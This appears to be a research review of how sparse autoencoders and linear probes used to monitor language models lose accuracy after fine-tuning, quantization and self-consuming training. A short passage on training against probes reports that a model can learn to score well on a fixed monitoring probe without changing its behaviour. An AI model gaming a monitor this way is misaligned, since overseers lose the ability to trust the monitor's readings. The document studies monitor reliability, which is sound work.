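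The authors' averages for Gemma-2-2B only partly support their conclusion that middle layers are the most vulnerable to pruning. Under magnitude pruning, explained variance and the second of the two ablation scores both fell slightly more in the late layers than in the middle ones. The evidence that middle layers are especially vulnerable is stronger for the two gentler pruning methods.

### Five generations on two models

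The experiments so far each involve a single change or a single training run. Gupte and colleagues tested whether damage accumulates when models train on their predecessors' text. They ran five generations of this self-consuming training on Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters, and on Gemma-2-2B, which has over two billion.

At each generation, the current model wrote about 5.1 million tokens, and the next model trained on them once. The current model's only prompt was a start-of-text marker. It sampled from its full probability distribution, so the sampling method did not exclude rare words. The matched control trained on the same number of tokens from the Pile, a public collection of books, web pages, code and other documents, with new text each generation. Training took a little over 300 weight updates per generation.

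The synthetic text made both models worse at predicting human-written text. By generation 5, Pythia's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 2.13 times its control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times its control's. Gemma's control improved over the generations. Pythia's control got worse at first, with perplexity rising from 23.2 to about 30 before levelling off, even though Pythia had already trained on the Pile before the experiment. Something in the training procedure apparently disturbed the model, and anyone comparing only with generation 0 would have attributed that effect to the synthetic text.

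Gupte and colleagues tested the original models' SAEs both frozen and refitted. They refitted an SAE by training it further on the activations of one later model, separately for each generation in each of the two lines. For Pythia, they used layer 8 of 12 and SAEs of three designs and three sizes (4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents). For Gemma, they used layers 5, 12 and 19 of 26, with 16,384 latents per SAE.

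### How they measured the damage

For any test score $m$, Gupte and colleagues define the damage at generation $t$ as

$$\mathrm{Damage}_m^{(t)} = s_m\Big[m\big(p_{\mathrm{real}}^{(t)}, S_{\mathrm{real}}^{(t)}\big) - m\big(p_{\mathrm{syn}}^{(t)}, S_{\mathrm{syn}}^{(t)}\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the model, $S$ is the SAE applied to it, and the subscripts stand for the line trained on human text and the line trained on synthetic text. The sign $s_m$ is $+1$ if a high score is good and $-1$ if a low score is good, so positive damage always means that the synthetic line did worse. Suppose a frozen SAE explains 80% of the variance in the control's activations and 70% in the synthetic model's. The damage is then 0.10.

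This measure isolates the effect of synthetic text, but it does not measure a user's total loss. If the SAE explained 90% of the variance in the original model, applying it to the synthetic model would lose 20 points. The damage score would count only 10 of those points, because the control also lost 10.

The simplest tests measure reconstruction and sparsity. Sparsity here means the average number of latents active on a token, or $L_0$. A higher $L_0$ makes the SAE's output harder to read because a person has to go through more labels per token. All models processed the same human-written web text in these tests, so differences in the models' own writing did not affect the scores.

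Another test measures whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a biography describes a person of a certain profession or whether a text is in a certain language. For each task, the experimenters find the latents whose average activation differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They train small probes on the top 1, 2 or 5 of these, and another probe on all latents. If the small probes get worse while the full probe does not, the information is still there but is spread across more latents.

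The remaining tests switch latents off. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a probe learns to recognise professions from data in which, say, every professor is male and every nurse is female. The probe therefore relies partly on gender. The experimenters set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and check whether the probe gets better at professions on balanced data. The score is

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}},$$

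where $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ are the probe's accuracies before and after the ablation, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe that learned professions directly. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the oracle reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one class, such as sports news, mainly affects that class's probe. Experimenters measure how much accuracy each probe loses, then subtract the average loss of the other probes from the loss of the targeted one. If the sports probe loses 15 percentage points and the others lose an average of 2, the score is 0.13.

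All these feature-level tests choose latents afresh for each model, so they show whether some small set of latents still works for a concept, but not whether it is the same set as before. Suppose latent 4,017 recognises French text in the original model, but latent 9,250 does so by generation 5. The test could show no damage, yet anyone relying on the old labels would be looking at the wrong latent. Even a perfect result in this study would therefore not have shown that labels survive.

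### Results after five generations

The table summarises the damage that Gupte and colleagues report relative to the control.

| Test | Pythia, frozen SAE | Pythia, refitted SAE | Gemma, frozen SAE | Gemma, refitted SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Grows over the generations | Mostly repaired | Small at layer 5, moderate at 12, large and growing at 19 | Almost fully repaired |
| Active latents per token | Grows over the generations | Much smaller, but not gone | Largest at layer 19 | Small excess left at layer 19 |
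| Probes on the top few latents | Grows, most of all for a single latent | Still damaged | Clearest at layer 12 | Largely repaired |
| SCR | Present for most numbers of ablated latents | Not consistently repaired | Appears in later generations, generally larger in deeper layers | Smaller, but not consistently gone |
| TPP | Near zero or changing sign | Near zero or changing sign | No clear pattern | Sometimes better, sometimes worse |

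The results for reconstruction are the most consistent. Damage to Pythia's frozen SAEs grew for every size and design of SAE, and was greatest for the largest. Developers may want large SAEs because more latents allow finer distinctions, but this result suggests that large SAEs could also become outdated sooner. That is still a guess, because the result covers only three sizes in one small model.

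Refitting closed most of the gap in both models. In terms of the previous section's linear theory, the main problem was a stale dictionary, and the new activations were not much harder to reconstruct than the control's. Gupte and colleagues conclude that an SAE that degrades after an update may need to be adapted rather than replaced.

That seems right for reconstruction, but the Pythia results are less reassuring for a user who inspects individual latents. After refitting, probes on one or a few latents remained worse than the control's, although probes on all latents showed little or no damage with either kind of SAE. The information was still present, but it was no longer concentrated enough for a person to find it in one place. Gemma showed no such lasting loss. Its largest reconstruction damage was at layer 19, where probing results rose and fell without a trend, while the clearest damage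 to probing was at layer 12. A developer could not have used reconstruction scores to identify which of these layers to worry about.

Gupte and colleagues suggest that late layers drift more because they represent meaning, which is more affected when the training text becomes narrower, while early layers mostly track the structure of tokens, which is similar in human and synthetic text. They did not test this explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that small changes in many early layers add up by layer 19. Chopra's latents also changed most in the late layer after ordinary fine-tuning, so the pattern may not be specific to synthetic text.

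### How far the results can be trusted

The most serious weakness is that Gupte and colleagues trained each line of models only once. Their error bars show how much the results vary when they refit an SAE with a different random seed, but not how much they would vary if the loop ran again from the start. The steady growth over five generations is not five independent confirmations of the same effect, because each model inherits the weights of the one before it, and a chance effect in generation 2 would still show up in generation 5. Chance is a less likely explanation for the reconstruction results, since two quite different models agree on them, but it could explain why the models disagree on probing.

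Gemma was trained in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Gupte and colleagues warn that very small updates can therefore round to zero. An estimate from the published settings suggests the effect could be large. In this format, a weight of 0.02 can only change in steps of about 0.00012. Gemma's learning rate was 0.00002, and with the optimizer used, a typical update is about as large as the learning rate. Such an update would leave that weight unchanged, and only weights below roughly 0.008 would move. Both of Gemma's lines were trained this way, so the comparison between them is still fair. But Gemma may have changed less than Pythia because fewer of its updates took effect, in which case its milder results are weak evidence about whether larger models are more robust.

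The missing comparison with a new SAE matters most for Pythia. Refitting began from the old dictionary, and the refitted SAE may have ended up with a poor arrangement of latents close to where it started. A new SAE might find one latent per concept again, which would mean that the refitting caused the scattering. If it didn't, the model itself would have changed how it stores the information. The 2025 pruning study by Gupte and colleagues gives no strong reason to expect a new SAE to do better, but pruning is a different kind of change. A new SAE would also need careful interpretation, because two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds can learn different latents.

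The experiment was also small. Its five generations amount to about 26 million tokens of training, roughly a millionth of the 22 trillion tokens that four of the K2-Horizon models trained on. More training per generation could do more damage, but developers normally mix in human-written text, and the models in this experiment got none. The study is good evidence that frozen SAEs can go stale faster on synthetic text than on human text, but it doesn't show how fast that would happen in a production model.

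### Could the activations have grown rather than turned?

An SAE can misread activations because they point in new directions or because they have become longer. A developer could correct a uniform change in length by multiplying every activation by a single number, without retraining. None of these studies separates the two causes for self-consuming training, so the answer is still a conjecture.

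Longer activations would damage some of the scores even if their directions stayed the same. For example, if an SAE misses 20% of the variance and the total variance is set to 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If the synthetic model's activations are 20% longer, and the reconstructions grow with them, the error rises to $0.20 \times 1.2^2 \approx 0.29$. The damage is 0.09, although the SAE still explains 80% of the variance. Longer activations would also raise $L_0$, as explained in the previous section.

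Differences in activation size between layers can also exaggerate the effect of depth. In their 2026 pruning study, Gupte and colleagues found that SAEs on the unpruned Gemma-2-2B had an average squared error of 0.43 in early layers and 14.3 in late ones, although they explained nearly the same share of the variance (90% and 87%). Activations are much larger in the late layers, so by these figures, losing one percentage point of explained variance adds roughly 25 times as much squared error there as in an early layer. Explained variance is the better measure for comparing layers, and it also shows the largest damage at layer 19, so the depth pattern is not just an artefact of activation size.

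Uniform growth in the activations can't easily explain the loss of explained variance, because the SAE's error and the total variance would grow by about the same factor, leaving their ratio nearly unchanged. Shrinking activations could lower explained variance by pushing latents below their thresholds, but that should also lower $L_0$, which rose. Most likely, the activations changed direction or grew more in some directions than in others. Overall growth may also have contributed to the rise in $L_0$ and squared error.

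In the linear model, the success of refitting is evidence that growth isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't settle the question for real SAEs, because further training can adjust their thresholds and offsets. An SAE could become sparse again by raising its thresholds, without changing the direction of any latent.

A direct test would take little compute: measure the average length of the activations in each model, rescale the activations to match the original model's average, and apply the frozen SAE again. Galichin and colleagues made a similar correction when they compared base and chat models, and still found different latents active. If rescaling removed most of the damage in the self-consuming models, a developer could keep the old dictionary and its directions, but if it removed little, the developer would have to refit the dictionary and check the labels again.

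## Does the damage depend on how the loop is run?

In the five-generation SAE experiment, Gupte and colleagues used only unfiltered synthetic text and started each generation from the previous one's weights. A developer might instead mix in human text, restart from the original model each time, or discard bad outputs. How the developer seeds the sampler also matters.

All of these choices affect how quickly a model's writing deteriorates. Whether they affect interpretability tools in the same way is mostly guesswork. The other studies in this section measured models' outputs, and none of them applied a probe or an SAE to a model from a mixed or filtered loop.

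### Replacing human text or adding to it

Shumailov and others published the best-known warning about model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) recounts that when language models were retrained on their own text, repeated phrases appeared within ten generations. The usual explanation is the build-up of sampling errors described earlier, along with errors from imperfect fitting.

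In the same year, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new data normally adds to old data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a corpus of children's stories. Each model wrote a new corpus of the same size, which either replaced the old data or joined it. With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose over the generations. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. A larger corpus alone didn't explain the difference: when the replacement corpus grew to the same size, the models still got worse, only more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so strictly speaking the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

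A simple linear model shows why accumulation helps. Suppose that fitting a model to one batch of data adds an error with variance $v$. If each generation trains only on a new batch from the last model, the variance after $n$ generations is $nv$. If all batches stay and count equally, the newest one makes up only $1/n$ of the data, and the fitted parameters change by

$$w_n = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n},$$

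where $e_n$ is the error from the newest batch. The total variance is then

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v,$$

however long the loop runs. A growing but purely synthetic corpus gives $v(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n})$, which has no upper limit. After 100 generations the three totals are $100v$ for replacement, $1.6v$ for accumulation and $5.2v$ for the growing synthetic corpus.

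Whether accumulation avoids collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if the error stays bounded. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, count a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. The accumulating model in the example does badly by that standard, because 100 batches of human data would have reduced its variance to $0.01v$. The second definition is closer to the matched control in the SAE experiment.

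Wu and colleagues also ask when collapse happens if many models learn from each other. They call a source stable if it never changes, as with human data or a model that is no longer being trained. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also has a stable source. But a model can avoid collapse without human data if its teachers receive information from stable sources. They prove this for linear regression and a broader class of statistical estimators, and their experiments on real data use images, so the result may not carry over to language models.

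In the SAE experiment's loop, the model learns only from itself. Most of K2-Horizon's synthetic text came from two finished models, which count as stable sources, so the five-generation results are a poor guide to how fast errors would build up in K2-Horizon.

None of this guarantees that an old tool will keep working. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained every model from new random weights, so a probe fitted to their first model would most likely have performed at chance on the second, even with all the original data still in the corpus. If each model instead starts from the previous model's weights, mixing in human text should help, since frozen SAEs did better on models trained only on human text. How much would be needed is unknown.

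### Restarting from the base model or continuing from the last one

In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared these options over 50 generations of OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In each generation, the current model wrote one continuation for each of 1,000 short passages of technical documentation. They then fine-tuned either the original model or the current one on the results. Their design allows mixing real and synthetic text within a fixed training budget, but the runs they report used only synthetic text.

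To track the damage, they had every model answer the same prompts and turned each answer into a vector $v_j$ of 384 numbers with a sentence encoder, a separate model that stayed fixed throughout. Their main measure is

$$U = \log\det\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j v_j^\top + \delta I\Big) - m \log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $m = 384$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. $U$ measures how large a volume the answers fill. When a model gives similar answers to different prompts, the vectors bunch together and $U$ falls.

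After 50 generations, $U$ had fallen by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 without them. Across 384 dimensions, these drops mean that the typical variance per dimension shrank by about a third with restarts and by 98% without them.

The gap took several generations to appear. After five generations the falls were 139 with restarts and 127 without, so carrying the weights forward had made no difference yet. The restarted line then levelled off, while the other fell further from generation 7 on. Liu and Han ran a similar comparison on StableLM-2-1.6B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. After three generations, continuing from the last model matched restarting from the base, and the continued line stayed level through generation 5. The two studies' results on restarting seem to conflict, perhaps only because the studies ran for different lengths of time.

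If tools degrade over generations as text does, the five generations of the SAE experiment could miss the worst of the damage. But the amount of training per generation differs between studies. Gu and colleagues made five passes over about 64,000 tokens in each generation, and Gupte and colleagues made one pass over 5.1 million.

The size of the effect in *SIGMA* is also uncertain. There was no matched control, so some of the narrowing could come from 250 passes of fine-tuning on short technical passages, whether or not a model wrote them. The line without restarts was also erratic. Its $U$ was 305 below the start at generation 35 and 1,285 below it at generation 36. By the end, a second, more conservative measure had fallen by 142 with restarts and by 2 without, which reverses the order of the two settings. Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the looseness of that measure, which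 is based on a worst-case bound.

For interpretability, the bigger limitation is that the vectors come from the sentence encoder, so they describe the model's answers. The model's activations may have changed quite differently. Computing $U$ on activations wouldn't be enough either, because a rotation leaves the determinant unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the determinant is 4 before and after the rotation, but the frozen autoencoder's error rises.

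Restarts should also protect a tool more directly, because each restarted model is only one round of training away from the base model. A probe or SAE fitted to the base model then only has to keep working after one round of weight changes, whereas without restarts the changes can add up. The training text may still become stranger over the generations, so restarts would probably limit the damage without preventing it.

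### Filtering the outputs

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses loops in which an imperfect verifier discards poor outputs before the next round of training. In linear regression, whether this filtering improves the next model depends on the verifier's bias, its strictness and the number of synthetic samples.

A made-up example shows how a filter can go wrong. Suppose a model correctly produces numbers that average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A verifier is wrongly centered on 0.5 and keeps only numbers within 1 of that. The numbers it keeps average 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.53. After one round, a model fitted to them has most of the verifier's error and has lost almost half of its spread. If the model had started with a larger error than the verifier's, the same filter could have improved its average, though with a similar loss of spread.

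Even a helpful filter could make a frozen tool less reliable. Sampling errors from different generations can partly cancel, but a filter shifts the data in the same direction every time. A filter that removes harmful text would also leave fewer examples of what a harmfulness probe is meant to detect. It is an open question whether this weakens the harmfulness feature inside the model.

Filters that judge one text at a time can also miss damage to the whole collection. Liu and Han removed texts that were too short or repetitive. In some of their loops, the same odd phrase eventually appeared in every text, but at least half of the outputs still passed because the phrase didn't make any single text repetitive enough to fail.

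Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, object that filtering and accumulation both require developers to know which text is synthetic. The objection is fair for many filters but seems wrong about accumulation, at least as Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested it, because they kept everything and never had to sort it. Myakala and colleagues propose screening whole collections for signs of machine writing, such as a shortage of rare phrases. In their small fine-tuning test, synthetic text did not lower accuracy, while removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm. The test is weak evidence about collapse because its synthetic text did not come from a repeated loop.

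### Reusing the random seed

A model uses random numbers to choose each token, and a seed determines those numbers. Liu and Han found that reusing a seed in the wrong way can turn slow drift into rapid collapse.

They generated text with vLLM, a common program for running language models. For each candidate token with probability $p$, vLLM draws a random number $q$ from an exponential distribution, and it outputs the token with the largest $p/q$. This selects every token with exactly the right probability. But if a user sends a batch of prompts with one seed, every prompt gets the same draws. A token that happens to get a very small draw at the tenth step will then win at the tenth step in many unrelated texts. If its draw is $x$, it wins in a share

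$$w = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

of the texts where it has probability $p$. For example, a token with a probability of 5% and a draw of 0.051, which is small enough to occur one time in twenty, wins in 38% of texts. Suppose that training on these texts raises its probability to 10%. If the next generation reuses the seed, the draw is again 0.051 and the token now wins in 63% of texts. With a new seed it would win in 10% on average.

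Liu and Han tested this on eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, restarting from the base weights in each generation. With one seed throughout, the share of four-word phrases that were unique fell from over 0.9 to between 0.045 and 0.38 in seven of the eight models after three generations. In one loop the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" went from 2 of 800 texts to all 800. For two of the models they also varied separately whether prompts shared their draws and whether the draws returned in each generation:

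| Seeding | Prompts share draws | Draws return each generation | Unique phrases, StableLM-2-1.6B | Unique phrases, StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| New shared seed each generation | Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One seed per prompt, reused | No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| All seeds independent | No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss of diversity occurred only when the draws were both shared and repeated. Even then, it didn't occur at temperature 0.7, which favours likely tokens more strongly, though diversity still fell slowly at that setting under either kind of seeding.

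By the third generation, training had changed the model's weights, so the problem was no longer confined to the sampler. When Liu and Han gave every prompt its own seed, the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B still opened 46% of its texts with the dominant phrase. An interpretability tool would therefore be applied to a changed model.

Independent seeds removed this cause of damage but left others. Five of the eight models showed only slow drift, but the other three, Granite-3.3-2B and two Qwen models, lost coherence within three generations. Granite's text turned into jumbled words and then into strings of brackets and other punctuation. Its unique-phrase score stayed near 1 throughout because nonsense rarely repeats phrases exactly. A developer who monitored only diversity would have missed the failure. Most of these results come from a single run with one training recipe, and it is unclear why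 the three models failed.

The seeding problem has probably affected published research. Liu and Han found the pattern in the code of a 2025 study of model collapse by Kazdan and others. In one part of the study's released data, generated by Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not claim to know how much this affected the study's conclusions.

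The SAE experiment could be vulnerable too, because Gupte and colleagues started every text from the same marker. Identical prompts that share a seed produce identical texts. Even separate seeds might cause trouble if they return in each generation, since the model would then keep retraining on much the same texts. Liu and Han found reused per-prompt seeds harmless, but they prepared a separate set of prompts for each generation. (The loop in *SIGMA* may have had this problem, as it used the same 1,000 passages every time and gave each a deterministic seed.)

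The matched control would not reveal such an error, because its human-written text involves no sampling. Any extra drift would therefore be counted as damage from synthetic text, and it would probably grow over the generations, as the reported damage does. Using a single seed for an experiment doesn't prove that the error occurred, because a script can derive a new sampling seed from it for every text. Ruling out the error requires checking how the generation script seeds each text and counting the duplicates within and between the five synthetic corpora.

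## Do probes keep working as a model is trained further?

Probes often stop working well when a model is trained further, although the property they were built to detect usually stays readable in the updated model. In the largest test so far, frozen probes lost at least 0.05 AUC in 45% of the results for fine-tuned models, but in only 2% of those for compressed models. In a smaller check, probes retrained on the updated models recovered almost all of the loss.

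Every experiment in this section involves a single update or one continuous stretch of further training, not a self-consuming loop. The experiments show how easily probes become unreliable as a model is trained further, but not whether training on model-written text makes the problem worse.

### Twelve updates to two models

Duan fitted linear probes to the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and applied them to updated copies of the same models. The probes covered four properties:

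- harmfulness, using prompts labelled harmful or harmless
- personal data, using texts with and without concrete personal information
- high stakes, using artificial prompts that describe low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same topics
- refusal, using unsafe prompts and safe ones that merely resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process

Despite its name, the refusal probe tests whether the activations separate two kinds of prompt, not whether the model goes on to refuse.

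Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes less memory to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method leaves an original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small addition to it,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where, in Duan's experiment, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, that means training 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Duan trained one addition on general instructions, one on refusals and safe behaviour, and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Duan then tested each of them twice, once as a separate addition and once merged permanently into the weights. For the last update, called QLoRA, Duan did the safety training on a model that was already quantized.

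Each cell is one probe at one layer of one updated model. Two models, four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five probes per layer would give 2,880 cells, but three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
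| Weight-only quantization (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Duan's explanation for the contrast, that quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes and fine-tuning is not, seems plausible. Almost exactly the same cells failed whether the LoRA weights were kept separate or merged into the model, so the cause must be the change in the weights rather than the way the model is run.

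Duan also concludes that fine-tuning a quantized model is especially damaging. The averages in the table don't establish this, because the QLoRA row contains only safety training, while each LoRA row mixes three kinds of training.

The evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests. The five probes at each layer share most of their training examples, and the merged models nearly duplicate the separate ones. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight training runs, four on each model. Duan repeated the safety training with three random seeds, and the median changes differed by at most 0.024, so the result is probably not a fluke of one run. However, two models are a small sample to generalise from.

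### Which probes failed

The property being probed mattered almost as much as the kind of update. The last column of the next table is calculated from Duan's counts. The rates for fine-tuning alone are higher than the overall rates, because a third of each property's cells involve quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops.

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change | Lost at least 0.05, all updates | Lost at least 0.05, fine-tuning only |
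|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data probes did so badly. First, concrete details like personal data may occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad distinction like harmfulness. Second, some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal data. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because in a later test these probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under all three updates, including safety training.

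AUC understates the damage for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the share of harmful prompts caught by the harmfulness probes fell by a median of 10 percentage points, while their AUC fell by only 0.024. For the high-stakes probes, the share caught fell by a median of 12 points and the AUC by 0.014.

Duan takes the stable refusal probes as a sign that developers can retrain a behaviour without making its probe stale. An independent test gives less reason for confidence. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), which is mainly about a different kind of probe, used the same source of prompts and the same six layers as Duan. After the models were fine-tuned on only 256 or 512 refusal examples, ordinary linear probes lost an average of 0.08 to 0.10 AUC on Qwen2.5-3B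 and 0.05 to 0.08 on Qwen2.5-7B.

One study reports an average and the other a median, which may account for part of the disagreement, since a few badly affected layers can lower an average a lot without moving the median. The fine-tuning data also differed. In both studies, quantization harmed probes less than fine-tuning did, though it still lowered probe performance by 0.02 to 0.04 on the 3B model.

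### Predicting which probes will fail

Retesting every probe after every update requires labelled examples from each domain. Duan therefore tried to predict the losses in accuracy using only information available before the updated model is tested. The predictors, such as random forests, used the model, property, layer, kind of update and the probe's original accuracy. They also used geometric measures, including the distance between the two classes' average activations and the spread within each class.

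For each test, Duan trained the predictors on one part of the grid and had them predict the change in AUC for the rest. Duan compared them with a lookup table that predicts the average change for similar cells, and scored both by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

| Held out from training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
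|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

Duan had set a gain of 0.05 as the threshold for success. The predictors passed it easily for unseen updates and narrowly for unseen properties, but failed to reach it for unseen models. There were only two models, so in that last test the predictors had to learn from one and predict the other. Duan also compared the best of about sixteen combinations of predictor and inputs with the best of only eight lookup tables. This gave the predictors a slight advantage, which makes the narrow pass less convincing.

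Most of the predictive power came from knowing the model, property, layer and update. In a separate comparison of inputs, these four alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding all the other inputs raised it only to 0.70. The predictor's typical error was 0.024, about half the size of a large drop, which is good enough to decide which probes to retest first. When a developer could retest only 30% of the cells, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simpler method. But it can't show for certain that a probe still works, and Duan does not recommend using it for that.

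### Evidence that the information moved

The 98% median recovery that Duan reports for newly fitted probes comes from 42 cells. At that rate, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948. A few cells could still have a real loss despite the high median.

Another test used no labels at all. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and the updated model, which gave pairs of activations, and fitted a linear map $A$ that turns the new activations back into approximately the old ones. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activation,

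$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top A h'_\ell + b),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the updated model's activation at layer $\ell$. One map per layer and update served the probes for all four properties, so Duan did not tailor it to any of them.

Duan tried this on 216 cells from three updates. In 105 of them, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and the map repaired the probe in all of the other 111. The personal-data probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Duan also tested random rotations and maps fitted to wrongly paired activations. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the right activations.

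The perfect success rate depends partly on a lenient criterion. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70. The recovered AUCs are more persuasive than the success rate because they nearly match the original ones. Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated. But AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the criterion could not have shown whether an old threshold still gave an acceptable number of false alarms.

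Fitting a new probe doesn't always restore accuracy. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a model to prefer text that a separate classifier rated as less toxic. Afterwards, existing toxicity probes had an AUC of 0.866, while newly fitted ones had only 0.770. If both kinds were scored on the same examples, lost information alone can't explain the gap, because a linear probe could still reach 0.866. The new probes may have had poorer training data, perhaps because a less toxic model produces fewer clear examples.

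Some developers use a probe's score as a training signal. A fixed probe can then soon become uninformative, because the model learns to score well on it without changing its behaviour. A new probe may still detect the property. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, newly fitted linear probes reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty after such training, close to the values before it.

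### Longer training in small models

A probe can fail almost completely after enough further training. Dingeto continued training three models and found that the accuracy of probes fitted beforehand fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The paper does not name the model where it reports this result, but the three runs match its smallest models, which are transformers with eight layers and activations 256 numbers long. Dingeto had trained these from scratch on artificial stories, made by filling a fixed template with names, places and objects, so the correct answer for each probe was known.

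Such a collapse is less likely after brief fine-tuning of a finished model. In a related experiment, Dingeto trained models of this kind for 3,000 steps, so another 1,500 would increase the training by half. A small model that is still learning a narrow artificial task may also reorganise its activations more than a large pretrained one.

Even so, the information was still there. The affine repair map mentioned earlier (a linear map plus a constant offset) restored the probes' original performance in all three models. Dingeto fitted it to about 7,000 pairs of activations, without labels. For one of the models, Dingeto also limited how many dimensions the map could change. Changing one or four did almost nothing, so correcting only the single direction that a probe reads would not have been enough. Nearly full recovery took between 16 and 64 dimensions.

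Dingeto also found a case in which further training did destroy information. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that made it keep track of 64 common words. At each position, a linear probe could then identify which of these words had occurred in the last 64 tokens and, if one of them was eight tokens back, which one it was. Dingeto then removed the extra objective, continued training with ordinary language modelling, and fitted new probes at every checkpoint.

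| Further training steps | AUC for recent words | Accuracy for the word eight tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% |

A model trained without the extra objective stayed at 0.77 to 0.80 and 12% to 15%. Ordinary training therefore removed most of the information that the extra objective had added, but preserved what the model normally keeps. This was true whether the training text resembled the original data or came from a different source. When Dingeto applied the extra objective at every tenth step, most of the added information survived.

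This suggests that a property is more likely to stay readable if the model's ordinary task depends on it. The evidence is limited, because each of these runs used a single seed and the probes tested simple facts about words. A developer who trains a model to make a property easy to monitor should at least check whether later training undoes that.

### Behaviour can change long before representations

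A model may stop writing something long before it stops representing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language with a known grammar. In the main experiment, each symbol can be written as any of six pairs of lower-level symbols, which work like synonyms. This choice is repeated over four levels to produce the visible tokens. They trained small transformers on the full language, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six pairs.

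The models quickly stopped producing the deleted synonyms, whose share fell from half to almost nothing. To test whether the models still processed deleted synonyms like allowed ones, Luo and colleagues replaced an allowed pair in a sequence with a deleted one and compared the activations. These remained nearly identical until the models had trained for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the models could still use deleted synonyms in the context to predict what came next.

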